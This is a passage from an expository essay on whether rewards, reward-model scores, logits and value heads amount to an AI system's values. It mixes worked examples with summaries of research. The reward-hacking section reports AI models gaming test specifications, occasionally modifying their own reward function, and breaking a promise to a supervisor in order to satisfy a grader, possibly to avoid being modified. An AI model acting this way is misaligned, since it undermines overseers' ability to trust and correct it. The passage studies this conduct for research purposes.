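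In a second experiment, Kwon and colleagues gave six models the same five past attempts at each problem and changed only the rewards. Models did better with true rewards than with either random or inverted ones in just 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. The past attempts did not help in 213 combinations, so the fairer figure is 14 of the remaining 147, or about 10%. They also counted ties as insensitivity to reward, which may understate the effect.

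The improvement seems to come mostly from having the past attempts in the prompt. With ten past programs but no rewards in its prompt, the share of Qwen's new programs that matched one of them rose from 16.3% to 34.3%. Adding true rewards made it copy the best program more often and the worst less often, but the reward changed the worst program's probability only about 14% as much as showing the program did. These were small and mid-sized models, and Song and colleagues used the larger GPT-4.1 for their puzzles, so some models may use rewards more than others. Improvement alone does not show that a model is pursuing the reward in its prompt. An activation that only recorded the last reward would also fail the condition that a value is distinct from belief.

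### Models that exploit their reward

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, for example by rewriting the tests that check a program. Language models often do this, and many people took it as evidence that Turner was wrong.

In a later reply, Turner separates two kinds of behaviour that go by this name. An agent that optimises reward tries to increase the reward itself, perhaps by overwriting the code that computes it. An agent that games a specification finds an unintended solution, such as hard-coding the answers that the tests expect, and may not be trying to increase the reward. Turner argues that almost all observed cases are of the second kind, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude could modify its own reward function but did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

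Turner also withdrew the 2022 essay's assumption that agents would learn about reward too late for it to become their main goal. Language models read about reward during pretraining, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the beginning. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely, but still does not expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may not have reward as its main goal, because it may be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well, or may want the reward as a means to something else.

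Højmark and colleagues tested models without relying on what the models write. They trained copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents about what the automatic grader rewards and what other people want. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other version these were reversed. A model that follows its developers should favour honesty in the first version and finishing the task in the second, while a model that follows its grader should do the opposite. The team put the claims in training documents because a capable model might recognise a claim in its prompt as a test.

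The tested models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Each had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish a coding task. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect also appeared in trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while the models' choices between other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little.

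This result is hard to fit into either of Turner's categories. The models had no opportunity to tamper with a number, but they did more than exploit a loophole. When the late model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished, which resembles the choice that defines a reward optimizer. The documents may have made honesty more prominent in general, since both versions of the documents reduced promise-breaking in the early model, but that cannot easily explain why the gap between the two versions was so much larger in the late model.

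The reward signal still does not qualify as a value here, because the models were responding to their beliefs about a grader. An internal representation of what the grader wants is a better candidate. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5 against such a representation changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. This suggests that the representation drives the model's choices. It does not show that satisfying the grader is an end in itself, because a model might do so to avoid being modified. The experiments on o3 cannot distinguish these two motives.

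### Reward as evidence

Standard reinforcement learning requires reward both to teach the agent and to be what the agent is trying to obtain. In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx traces much of the confusion about reward to these two requirements and argues that nothing in humans or other animals can meet both.

If reward is an innate signal that food, sex or injury triggers, it is simple enough to drive learning. But if this signal is also what people ultimately value, they pursue science or love only as a means to it, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces it. Manipulating one's own reward signal in this way is called wireheading. If reward is the achievement of someone's goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish, people could plausibly value it. But people acquire these goals by learning, and learning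 from this kind of reward requires already having a goal.

De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about a further quantity, "basic value", which the mind estimates and pursues. In the same way, a signal from the retina changes someone's estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina. On this view, estimates of basic value can also change without a new reward signal. For example, a person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

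A small calculation shows the difference this makes. Suppose a diner thinks there is a 50% chance that a new dish is worth eating again. A pleasant signal occurs 90% of the time if it is and 30% of the time if it is not. After the signal, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

If the diner then learns that a drug was making everything taste pleasant, the signal is no longer evidence for either hypothesis and the probability returns to 50%. If the diner had valued the signal itself, the drug would have given them what they wanted. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, an essay with a similar proposal, gives the opposite case, in which someone discounts their disgust at a dish of insects because they know they find all insects disgusting.

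Everitt and Hutter (2016) developed a similar idea earlier in AI safety. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, they designed agents that learn a utility function from the reward signal, and constrained the agents' actions to remove the incentive to wirehead. De Font-Reaulx also argues that ordinary temporal-difference learning still reaches the right estimates if the signal is accurate on average. The learning fails if the signal is systematically wrong, as when basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

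One objection to treating reward as evidence is that evidence must be evidence of something. De Font-Reaulx answers that basic value is whatever quantity regulates motivation in the right way, and that a person could pursue holiness even if nothing in the world were holy. This avoids committing to objective values but makes it hard to say when a reward signal is misleading. The account is also about natural agents, and a network that has learnt only a habit may not estimate any hidden quantity. If a network did estimate one, the estimate would be the candidate for its value, and the reward would be only one input to it.

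### What a reward model's score means

For chatbots, the reward is often the score that a reward model gives each answer. Developers usually train the reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the scores of two answers into the probability that a person would prefer the first:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the model predicts that people will prefer A 82% of the time. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the difference, so the prediction stays the same.

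A score of 12 is therefore not good or bad in itself. The formula also does not fix how scores for different prompts compare, because training only compares answers to the same prompt. The difference between two scores does not measure how much the labellers care. It will be large if nearly all of them slightly prefer one greeting to another, and close to zero if they are evenly split over a moral question that they all feel strongly about.

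The score is also the verdict of a different network from the chatbot. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the policy that training aims at when it includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model's probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\beta$ sets how strongly the score counts, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model chooses A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time, $\beta$ is 1, and the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. Even perfect training raises the probability of A to only about 33%. The chatbot would still usually give B, the lower-scoring answer, so its preferences can't be read from the scores.

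After training, changing the reward model has no effect on a chatbot that runs without it. In best-of-n sampling, however, a program generates several answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Changing the reward model can then change which answer the combined system returns, even though the network that wrote the answers stays the same.

### Whether a network that only scores could have values

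A reward model might still have values of its own. It rates some answers above others, which looks like a clear case of evaluation. If desire requires only evaluation, a reward model seems a stronger candidate for having desires than many agents.

Butlin's output condition counts against treating a reward model's score as a value, because it requires the score to motivate something like pursuit or avoidance. A reward model has no options to choose between and does nothing differently after giving a high score. The conditions about predicting and driving choice therefore apply only if the reward model is part of a larger system that acts. The model is also trained to forecast people's preferences, which it can do without sharing them, just as a shop assistant can predict which wines customers will buy without liking any of them.

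Reward-based theories of desire do not clearly imply that a reward model has desires, because they tie desire to learning, and a finished reward model does not learn from the scores it gives. If anything had desires on such a theory, it would be the reward model and the chatbot together during training.

The wine comparison is inconclusive because developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. The reward model may keep internal states that would have counted as values in a system that acted, and its scores may reflect more than the labellers' preferences.

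### Love and freedom

Christian and colleagues tested whether reward models carry over preferences from the language models they are built on. They studied ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma, using 54 variations of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and the same question about the worst thing. They then compared how the models ranked words from a psychological dictionary. Some words concern agency, meaning individual achievement ("success", "freedom"), and others concern communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends").

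For the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), meaning the averages were a little under half a standard deviation apart. Among the ten highest-scoring words in the whole vocabulary, the Gemma models had on average five communion words and no agency words. The Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they also favoured communion, but less strongly.

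Model size could explain some of this, because three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama models had more than 8 billion. To control for such differences, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preferences or more, which still did not remove a similar gap between these models and ones built on Alibaba's Qwen.

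The controlled runs show that two reward models can learn from the same labellers and still rank freedom and love differently, though one-word answers are a narrow test and the study covers only a few model families. The scores therefore reflect more than what the labellers wanted. It is less clear whether they show a preference of the reward model's own. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma models gave these words before reward-model training. A tendency to score "freedom" highly could therefore begin as just a tendency to expect that word as the answer.

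## Output logits and log-probabilities

A chatbot's logits set the probability of every token, whereas a reward model's score has no effect on what the chatbot writes once training is over. The logits are therefore an obvious candidate for the chatbot's desires on a motivational account, on which desires are whatever turns a system's expectations into behaviour.

Logits meet two of the six conditions almost by definition. They predict choice, because a higher logit makes a token more probable, and they drive choice, because adding enough to a token's logit can make the model produce it. Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the softmax probabilities, rank the possible tokens in the same order.

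Economists also use the softmax formula, to model a person who compares options by their utility but makes random errors. If tea has a utility of 2 and coffee a utility of 1, the person picks tea 73% of the time. A language model applies the same formula to its logits, so if the logits are read as utilities, the model looks like an agent that usually picks what it likes best.

However, many systems have this form without wanting anything. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, show that the same exponential formula covers image classifiers, diffusion models that generate pictures, and word2vec, an early method for representing words as vectors. Depending on the system, a good score can mark a plausible observation or a desirable outcome. Anyone can write a set of positive probabilities as a softmax by using their logarithms as the logits. For example, a weather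 forecast with a 73% chance of rain gives rain a "logit" about 1 higher than no rain, whether or not the forecaster wants rain.

### From logits to a reward

A more ambitious argument is that each logit is an estimate of future reward. It comes from "soft" reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) sets out the link between such agents and softmax. In *From r to Q* (2024), Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues applied this link to language models and concluded that every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward.

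The derivation treats writing as a series of actions. The situation $s$ is the text so far, the action $a$ is the next token, and the next situation $s'$ is the text with that token added. For simplicity, the derivation gives the variety bonus a weight of 1 and does not discount future rewards.

First, read the logits as soft Q-values, $Q(s,a)$. The soft value of a situation is then the logarithm of the summed exponentials:

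$$V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

The soft value is a smoothed maximum. For logits of 2 and 1 it is 2.31, and the part above 2 comes from the variety bonus. As the weight of the bonus shrinks to zero, the soft value approaches the ordinary maximum.

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives the probability of a token in terms of these two quantities:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

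The soft Bellman equation states that the Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to, so $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$. Rearranging it gives the reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s')$$

When the text ends, the remaining value is 0.

Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" (logit 2) or "No" (logit 1), and then adds either a full stop or an exclamation mark (logit 0 each). The value after either word is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Subtracting this from each word's logit gives a recovered reward of 1.31 for "Yes" and 0.31 for "No".

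Any language model, including one with random weights, is a perfect optimiser of the reward recovered from it. Being optimal for some reward is therefore no evidence that a network has aims.

### The constant that softmax ignores

Because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit at one position, the constant can differ from one text to another. Call it $c(s)$. It raises $Q(s,a)$ by $c(s)$ and $V(s')$ by $c(s')$, so the recovered reward becomes

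$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) - c(s')$$

In the example, adding 5 to the logits of both punctuation marks after "Yes" changes the rewards but not how the model writes.

| Token | Probability | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 73% | 1.31 | −3.69 |
| "No" | 27% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Either mark after "Yes" | 50% | 0 | 5 |
| Either mark after "No" | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Someone who read the second set of rewards would conclude that the model dislikes "Yes" and only writes it to reach the punctuation.

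This change is an example of potential-based shaping. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that the best policy stays the same if one multiplies the reward by a positive number or adds a term of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where the potential $\Phi$ is any function of the situation. Here $\gamma$ is 1 and $\Phi$ is $-c$. The paper also proves that any other change can make a worse policy look best, unless one assumes more about the environment.

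Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that the added reward must not give a net gain for going in a circle. If a robot gains a point for each step towards a door and loses nothing for stepping back, it can gain points by pacing back and forth. With a potential, it loses the points it gained from stepping forward when it steps back.

Watching an agent learn may not reveal its reward either. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping rewards but starts with Q-values set from the potential function. For a broad class of policies, the two learners behave identically.

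Training could in principle fix the constants, but ordinary next-token training does not. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) shows that next-token training is a special case of a method for inferring rewards from behaviour, with one term set to zero. That term penalises a model when a token's log-probability does not match the change in value from one text to the next. Without it, the training objective does not tie the value of one text to the value of another.

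*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) treats the log of the summed exponentials of the logits as a measure of the model's confidence rather than of how good the situation is. In tests on the puzzle game Sokoban, the negative of this quantity at action tokens correlated at 0.54 with how much the rewards varied between attempts, so it can carry useful information in practice. But adding 5 to every logit would raise both the apparent confidence and the apparent value without changing any probability.

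*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) treats each token as a complete episode with its own reward. The same probabilities fit both this reading, in which only the next token's reward counts, and the soft-Q reading, which includes rewards over the whole continuation.

### The reward of a whole completion

The arbitrary constants matter less when the rewards of a whole completion are added together. Substituting $Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s)$ into the formula for the reward gives

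$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$$

In the sum over $n$ tokens, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} r(s_t,a_t) = \log \pi(\text{completion} \mid \text{prompt}) + V(s_1) - V(s_{n+1})$$

For "Yes" followed by a full stop, the log-probability is −1.01 and the value at the start is 2.31, so the total is 1.31. The shift of 5 does not change this total.

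The start term is the same for every answer to a prompt and the end term is 0, so ranking answers by their recovered reward gives the same order as ranking them by how likely the model is to write them. Saying that the model wants to give the answer with the highest reward therefore means only that this answer is its most probable one.

### Endogenous reward

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same equations. It argues that any language model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general-purpose reward model, which it calls the endogenous reward.

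The argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. One such method looks for the Q-function whose softmax makes the expert's actions most probable. Next-token training looks for the logits whose softmax makes the training text most probable. If the text is the expert's behaviour, these are the same problem, so the logits are a solution for the Q-function.

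Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrations are optimal or nearly so, and Li and colleagues assume in their proofs that the text comes from an expert who is optimal for an unknown true reward. This assumption is reasonable for a chess champion's games but poor for forum posts, where a common mistake counts as a demonstration of what to write. Li and colleagues also accept that even complete knowledge of the expert's policy would not reveal the true reward, because of the shaping problem. Their guarantee therefore covers only comparisons between two answers to the same prompt.

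On RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, the endogenous reward of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 70.2%, against 70.1% for the best purpose-built reward model in the comparison. The endogenous reward did much better on chat (84.7% against 69.5%) and somewhat worse on mathematics, code and safety. The Qwen model had already received instruction training, so the result does not show how well a purely pretrained model would do.

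Its judgments also change with the instructions. Li and colleagues tested the model on four kinds of content, with a system prompt for each. It chose the right answer in 77% of the academic comparisons with the academic prompt, but in only 32% of them with the prompt for literature and art. This flexibility helps users who want to adapt the judge, but it counts against treating the reward as a value with a stable owner.

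Li and colleagues also trained a mathematical version of Qwen to increase its endogenous reward, which raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. Because the total reward is the log-probability of the answer plus a constant, this training mostly makes the model's most likely answers more likely. They show that a second round would bring no further improvement, and they warn that the method could reinforce the model's biases.

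*LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) criticises endogenous reward for measuring how likely a step is rather than whether it is sound. A familiar but invalid step in a proof can therefore score higher than an unusual valid one. The paper calls this "mimetic bias" and tries to correct it by comparing each step with other solutions that reached a verified answer.

### The implicit reward of direct preference optimisation

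Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also defines a reward from probabilities, but it compares the trained model with a reference model. The reference is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the policy that ordinary reward training with a penalty for drifting would aim at, and solve for the reward:

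$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, so increasing it has the opposite effect to increasing the $\beta$ in the previous section's formula. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

In the previous section's example, perfect training with $\beta$ set to 1 raised answer A from 10% to about 33% and lowered B from 90% to about 67%. Working backwards, the implicit reward is $\log(0.33/0.10)$, or 1.20, for A and $\log(0.67/0.90)$, or −0.30, for B. The difference is 1.5, the same as the difference between the reward model's scores.

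The trained model's log-probabilities still rank B above A, so someone looking only at them would miss that training had favoured A.

The size of the implicit reward can be misleading too. In the same example, its average over the starting model's answers is $0.1 \times 1.20 + 0.9 \times (-0.30)$, or −0.15, although training did what the reward required. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that this average is always negative once the model differs from its reference. If developers first train the reference on the preferred answers, the implicit reward of those answers tends to fall during DPO, but their lead over the rejected answers grows, so the fall does not indicate a weaker preference for them.

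Single tokens can also have implicit rewards. In one example, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The implicit reward picked out the erroneous tokens, even though the model had learnt only from comparisons of whole summaries.

They then searched for more probable completions from the same kind of model, which in theory is the same as searching for a higher reward. Keeping five candidate texts at a time instead of one raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-chosen ones by 10 to 15 percentage points. Keeping more than five candidates made the summaries much longer and worse. So the implicit reward is informative near the model's usual output but becomes unreliable when a search raises it too far.

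### Why implicit reward models generalise worse

An explicit reward model adds a linear output to a language model's final activations, whereas an implicit one uses a ratio of probabilities. Both can start from the same language model and use the same training data and objective. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates why the implicit kind often does worse on new examples.

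In their simplest experiment, the prompts asked whether a model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers agreed and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of reward model learnt to rank the original answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked 100% of the pairs correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

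Razin and colleagues attribute the failure to how each model learns. In an explicit model, a training example's effect on another answer's score depends on how similar their activations are, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar activations. In an implicit model, the effect also depends on whether the answers share tokens, so raising the score of one wording can lower the score of another with the same meaning. In a simplified case with one-token answers and fixed activations, they prove that an implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on unseen tokens however long it trains.

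They then compared the two kinds on realistic data, using six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
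| Mathematics | A different mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models were worse at handling changes in wording but better at handling a change of subject from chat to mathematics and code.

Another possible explanation is that an implicit model has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them, and producing them is often harder. Razin and colleagues tested this with the puzzle of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit models distinguished valid from invalid routes 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit ones, even though they never produced a valid route.

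In the paraphrase experiment, the explicit reward models showed that the models' activations distinguished agreement from disagreement, but the ratio of probabilities depended mostly on how the opinion was worded. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of whether a system favours an opinion, because rewording the opinion can reverse the result.

### Authors, wordings and outcomes

A pretrained model's logits predict text written by many people with opposed aims. If half of the columnists in the training data support one football team and half support its rival, the model may give the two teams' names equal logits. These logits reflect a split among columnists who each have a favorite, and do not show that the model is indifferent between the teams. Likewise, a model that continues a villain's speech well gives high logits to threats. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give the example of a misconception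 that 50% of people believe. Developers want a model to have information about it, but not to assert it in half of its answers. A pretrained model's log-probabilities mainly measure what an author is likely to write next, so they fail the condition that a value is distinct from belief.

Another problem is that probability is divided among the different wordings of an answer. Suppose a model accepts an invitation with one phrase 40% of the time and declines it with six others, each 10% of the time. The most probable phrase is an acceptance, but the model declines 60% of the time. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities. A hundred-token answer in which every token has a probability of 90% has a total probability of about 0.003%, so a one-word answer with a probability of 1% is nearly 400 times as likely. Researchers can add up the probabilities of all phrases with the same meaning,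 but they have to decide which phrases those are. The result is closer to a utility estimated from choices between outcomes than to a quantity the network computes at its output.

Finally, log-probabilities apply to tokens rather than outcomes. Christian and colleagues note that the log-probabilities of any two models define an implicit reward, as if one model were the result of training the other. They used this reward to study the difference between Llama and Gemma that reward models built on them inherit. The raw ratios were largest for junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they gave more weight to tokens that at least one model was likely to produce. For the question about the greatest thing ever, the token that most favoured Llama was "Freedom". The token that most favoured Gemma was a pair of asterisks, which makes text bold in Markdown, followed by "Love".

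The asterisks score higher than "Love" because of how Gemma formats its answers, and few people would conclude that Gemma values bold type more. The score for "Love" may also reflect a habit of wording. In the soft-Q derivation, a token's only effect is to make the text longer, so we cannot tell from the recovered reward whether a model wants more love in the world or just tends to write the word.

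### Models trained by reinforcement

The best reply to these objections concerns models trained by reinforcement with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. For these models, the soft-Q equations describe the target of training and are more than a way of rewriting the probabilities. If training reaches its optimum, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

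The right-hand side is the token's advantage, which takes later rewards into account. For example, a model may learn to write "Wait" before it checks its working. The word itself earns no reward, but its probability rises if the checks lead to more correct answers. The change in its logit then reflects the word's consequences, unlike a count of how often people write "Wait".

There is some evidence that such a comparison can recover what training put into a model. Christian and colleagues trained a version of Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and their weighted ratio identified those words better than the other measures they tried. Because the training was supervised and targeted only a handful of words, this is a much easier case than recovering what a model learnt from reinforcement on long tasks.

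The reply shows that logits can carry information about consequences, but it depends on a comparison between two models. The finished chatbot does not compute the ratio and usually runs without the reference model. The equation also assumes that training included the penalty and reached its optimum. The agent at the junction had no such penalty, and further training widened the gap between its logits from 0.85 to about 4.6 while the Q-values stayed the same. If we read those logits as soft Q-values, the right-hand prize would seem to matter far more to the agent after the further training, although the prize had not changed.

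Even a perfect recovery of the reward from the logits would give only the reward used in training, up to a shaping term. Turner's argument that a network need not pursue that reward would still apply. If one agent turns right from habit and another because it expects a prize, but both do so with the same probability, the gap between the logits is the same in both agents.

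## Value heads, and the difference between ends and means

An agent that turns right because it expects a prize needs some estimate of what turning right will bring. Engineers give many agents an output for this purpose, called the value head or critic. It is an obvious place to look for what an agent wants, because this output rises when the agent is on course for more reward.

### How a value head learns

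In temporal-difference learning, the training program compares the head's estimates before and after each step:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $V(s)$ is the estimate before it and $V(s')$ is the estimate after it. The result, $\delta$, is the temporal-difference error.

Suppose the agent's value head outputs 1.2 at the junction and 1.8 one step to the right. The agent goes right and receives no reward, so the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 1.8 - 1.2 = 0.42$. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for the junction rises to 1.242. Going left would have earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, so the error would have been −0.2 and the estimate would have fallen to 1.18. For a policy that goes right 70% of the time, the average error is 0.234, so the estimate tends to rise. The average error reaches zero when the estimate is 1.43, which is the expected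 return for that policy.

In a neural network, the program changes weights that many situations share, so correcting the estimate for one situation also changes the estimates for similar ones. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) train the value head to reduce the squared difference between its output and a target return.

The head therefore forecasts the return that one particular policy will get. As the policy improves, an accurate reading at the junction rises from 1.43 towards 1.62, although the prizes stay the same. If the agent gets worse and goes right only 30% of the time, the reading falls to 1.19. Practice raises the reading because it makes the agent better at getting the prize, without making the agent want it more, so the reading does not measure the strength of a desire.

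### What happens when the head is removed

In PPO, the training program uses the output of the value head (the critic) to calculate advantages, and the policy network (the actor) chooses the actions. After training, an engineer can delete the critic, keeping any layers it shares with the actor, and the agent will behave exactly as before. The same is true of many other networks with an actor and a critic, such as one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

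The head can still influence the policy during training. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that a critic with its own network tends to bias the policy's updates in ways that make the critic's task easier. This affects which situations the agent explores.

Separate actors and critics also learn different things. Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor only has to decide whether to accept or reject the current part. An accurate critic must also represent how many parts are left, because each one is a chance for more reward. Garcin and colleagues measured how well the internal features of a PPO agent trained on video games distinguished consecutive moments from unrelated ones. Giving the actor and critic separate networks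 lowered this measure by 96% for the actor and raised it by 324% for the critic. So the critic may contain much information about the future that the actor does not use.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses its value head when it plays. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that outputs a probability for each move and, from its value head, an estimate of the final result, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The value head was trained on the results of finished games, not on temporal differences. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations, favouring moves that it has tried less often, that the network assigns a high probability, and that have led to positions with high estimates.

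For example, suppose one move leads to positions rated 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2, and another leads to positions rated 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The averages are 0.2 and 0.4, so the program searches the second move more, other things being equal. It then chooses between moves according to how often it has visited them. Without the value head, the program would have no rating for any position before the end of the game.

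The deep Q-network has no separate policy, and *Learning to Play* (2026) calls its method, Q-learning, "critic-only". The program takes the action with the highest Q-value, apart from occasional random exploration. Unlike logits, Q-values have a fixed scale. Adding 5 to all of them would not change the agent's choice, but it would make every forecast wrong by 5, and further training would correct the error.

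AlphaZero's ratings and a deep Q-network's outputs both drive choice, but training corrects them as it would correct a belief, by comparing them with what happens. They resemble desires because of the rule that picks high numbers. If a programmer reversed that rule, AlphaZero would look for positions with low estimates for itself and try to lose, using the same forecasts. The value head alone therefore does not determine what the program is trying to achieve.

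It is also unclear whose value the number would be. AlphaZero's network evaluates positions for both players during training, so the best candidate is the network together with the search, playing one side of a particular game.

### Keys and chests

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for opening a chest and nothing for picking up the key. With the key in hand and the chest due to open on the third step from now, the expected return is $0.9^2$, or 0.81. If there is no other key, losing it would reduce the expected return to 0. The value head therefore rates holding the key highly, although the key is useful only because it opens the chest. The value would also be 0.81 if the agent were about to receive a reward of 0.81 for the key itself.

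The difference appears if one follows the estimates from step to step. When the estimates are accurate and the outcome of each step is certain, the temporal-difference error is zero, and the reward for a step is

$$r = V(s) - \gamma V(s')$$

The estimate is 0.729 just before the agent picks up the key and 0.81 just afterwards. Since $0.729 - 0.9 \times 0.81 = 0$, picking up the key brought no reward. The estimate is 1 just before the chest opens and 0 afterwards, so opening it brought a reward of 1. An observer can use this calculation to separate means from rewarded ends, but needs an accurate value head, the discount factor and a record of the steps. As with logits, the calculation recovers only the reward used in training.

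### The devaluation test

Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats. A rat may press a lever because it wants the food, or out of habit because food followed in the past. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine did much of the work to distinguish the two. In *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (1994), they proposed that hunger and thirst control goal-directed actions through two separate processes. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, sets out two criteria for goal-directed action from Dickinson and Cecilia Heyes. The animal must know how its action relates to the outcome, and it must in some sense want the outcome.

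*Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes the usual experiment. A rat learns in separate sessions to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution. The experimenter then gives the rat as much of one reward as it wants, so that this reward loses its appeal. Finally, the rat can press both levers, but neither delivers anything. Rats typically press the lever for the devalued reward less often. Withholding the rewards is essential because otherwise the rat could learn during the test that pressing the lever now brings something it does not want.

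Pairing food with a drug that causes sickness also devalues it. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that rats with a habit keep pressing the lever even though they would reject the pellet. Long training often produces habits, but the amount of training alone does not determine whether one forms. In one procedure, pressing was still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewarded presses, whereas other procedures can produce a habit in about 360. Rats formed a habit when a 30-second tone always brought at least one reward, but their pressing stayed goal-directed when only half of the tones did.

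*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) connects this difference to two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-based system predicts the outcome of an action and then evaluates it, so it can respond at once when the outcome loses its appeal. A model-free system stores an estimate built up from past rewards, which changes only with new experience. Value heads and deep Q-networks normally store estimates this way.

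In an equivalent test for a network, engineers could train an agent to press one lever for food, with a reward of 1, and another for water, with a reward of 0.8. The reward comes one step after the press, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the Q-values are 0.9 and 0.72. The engineers would then train the agent in a room with no levers, where food gives a reward of −1, until it refuses food. Finally, they would freeze the weights and return the agent to the levers, which would deliver nothing. A deep Q-network would probably still output about 0.9 for the food lever and press it. An agent that predicted the food and evaluated it afresh would calculate −0.9 for that lever and choose water.

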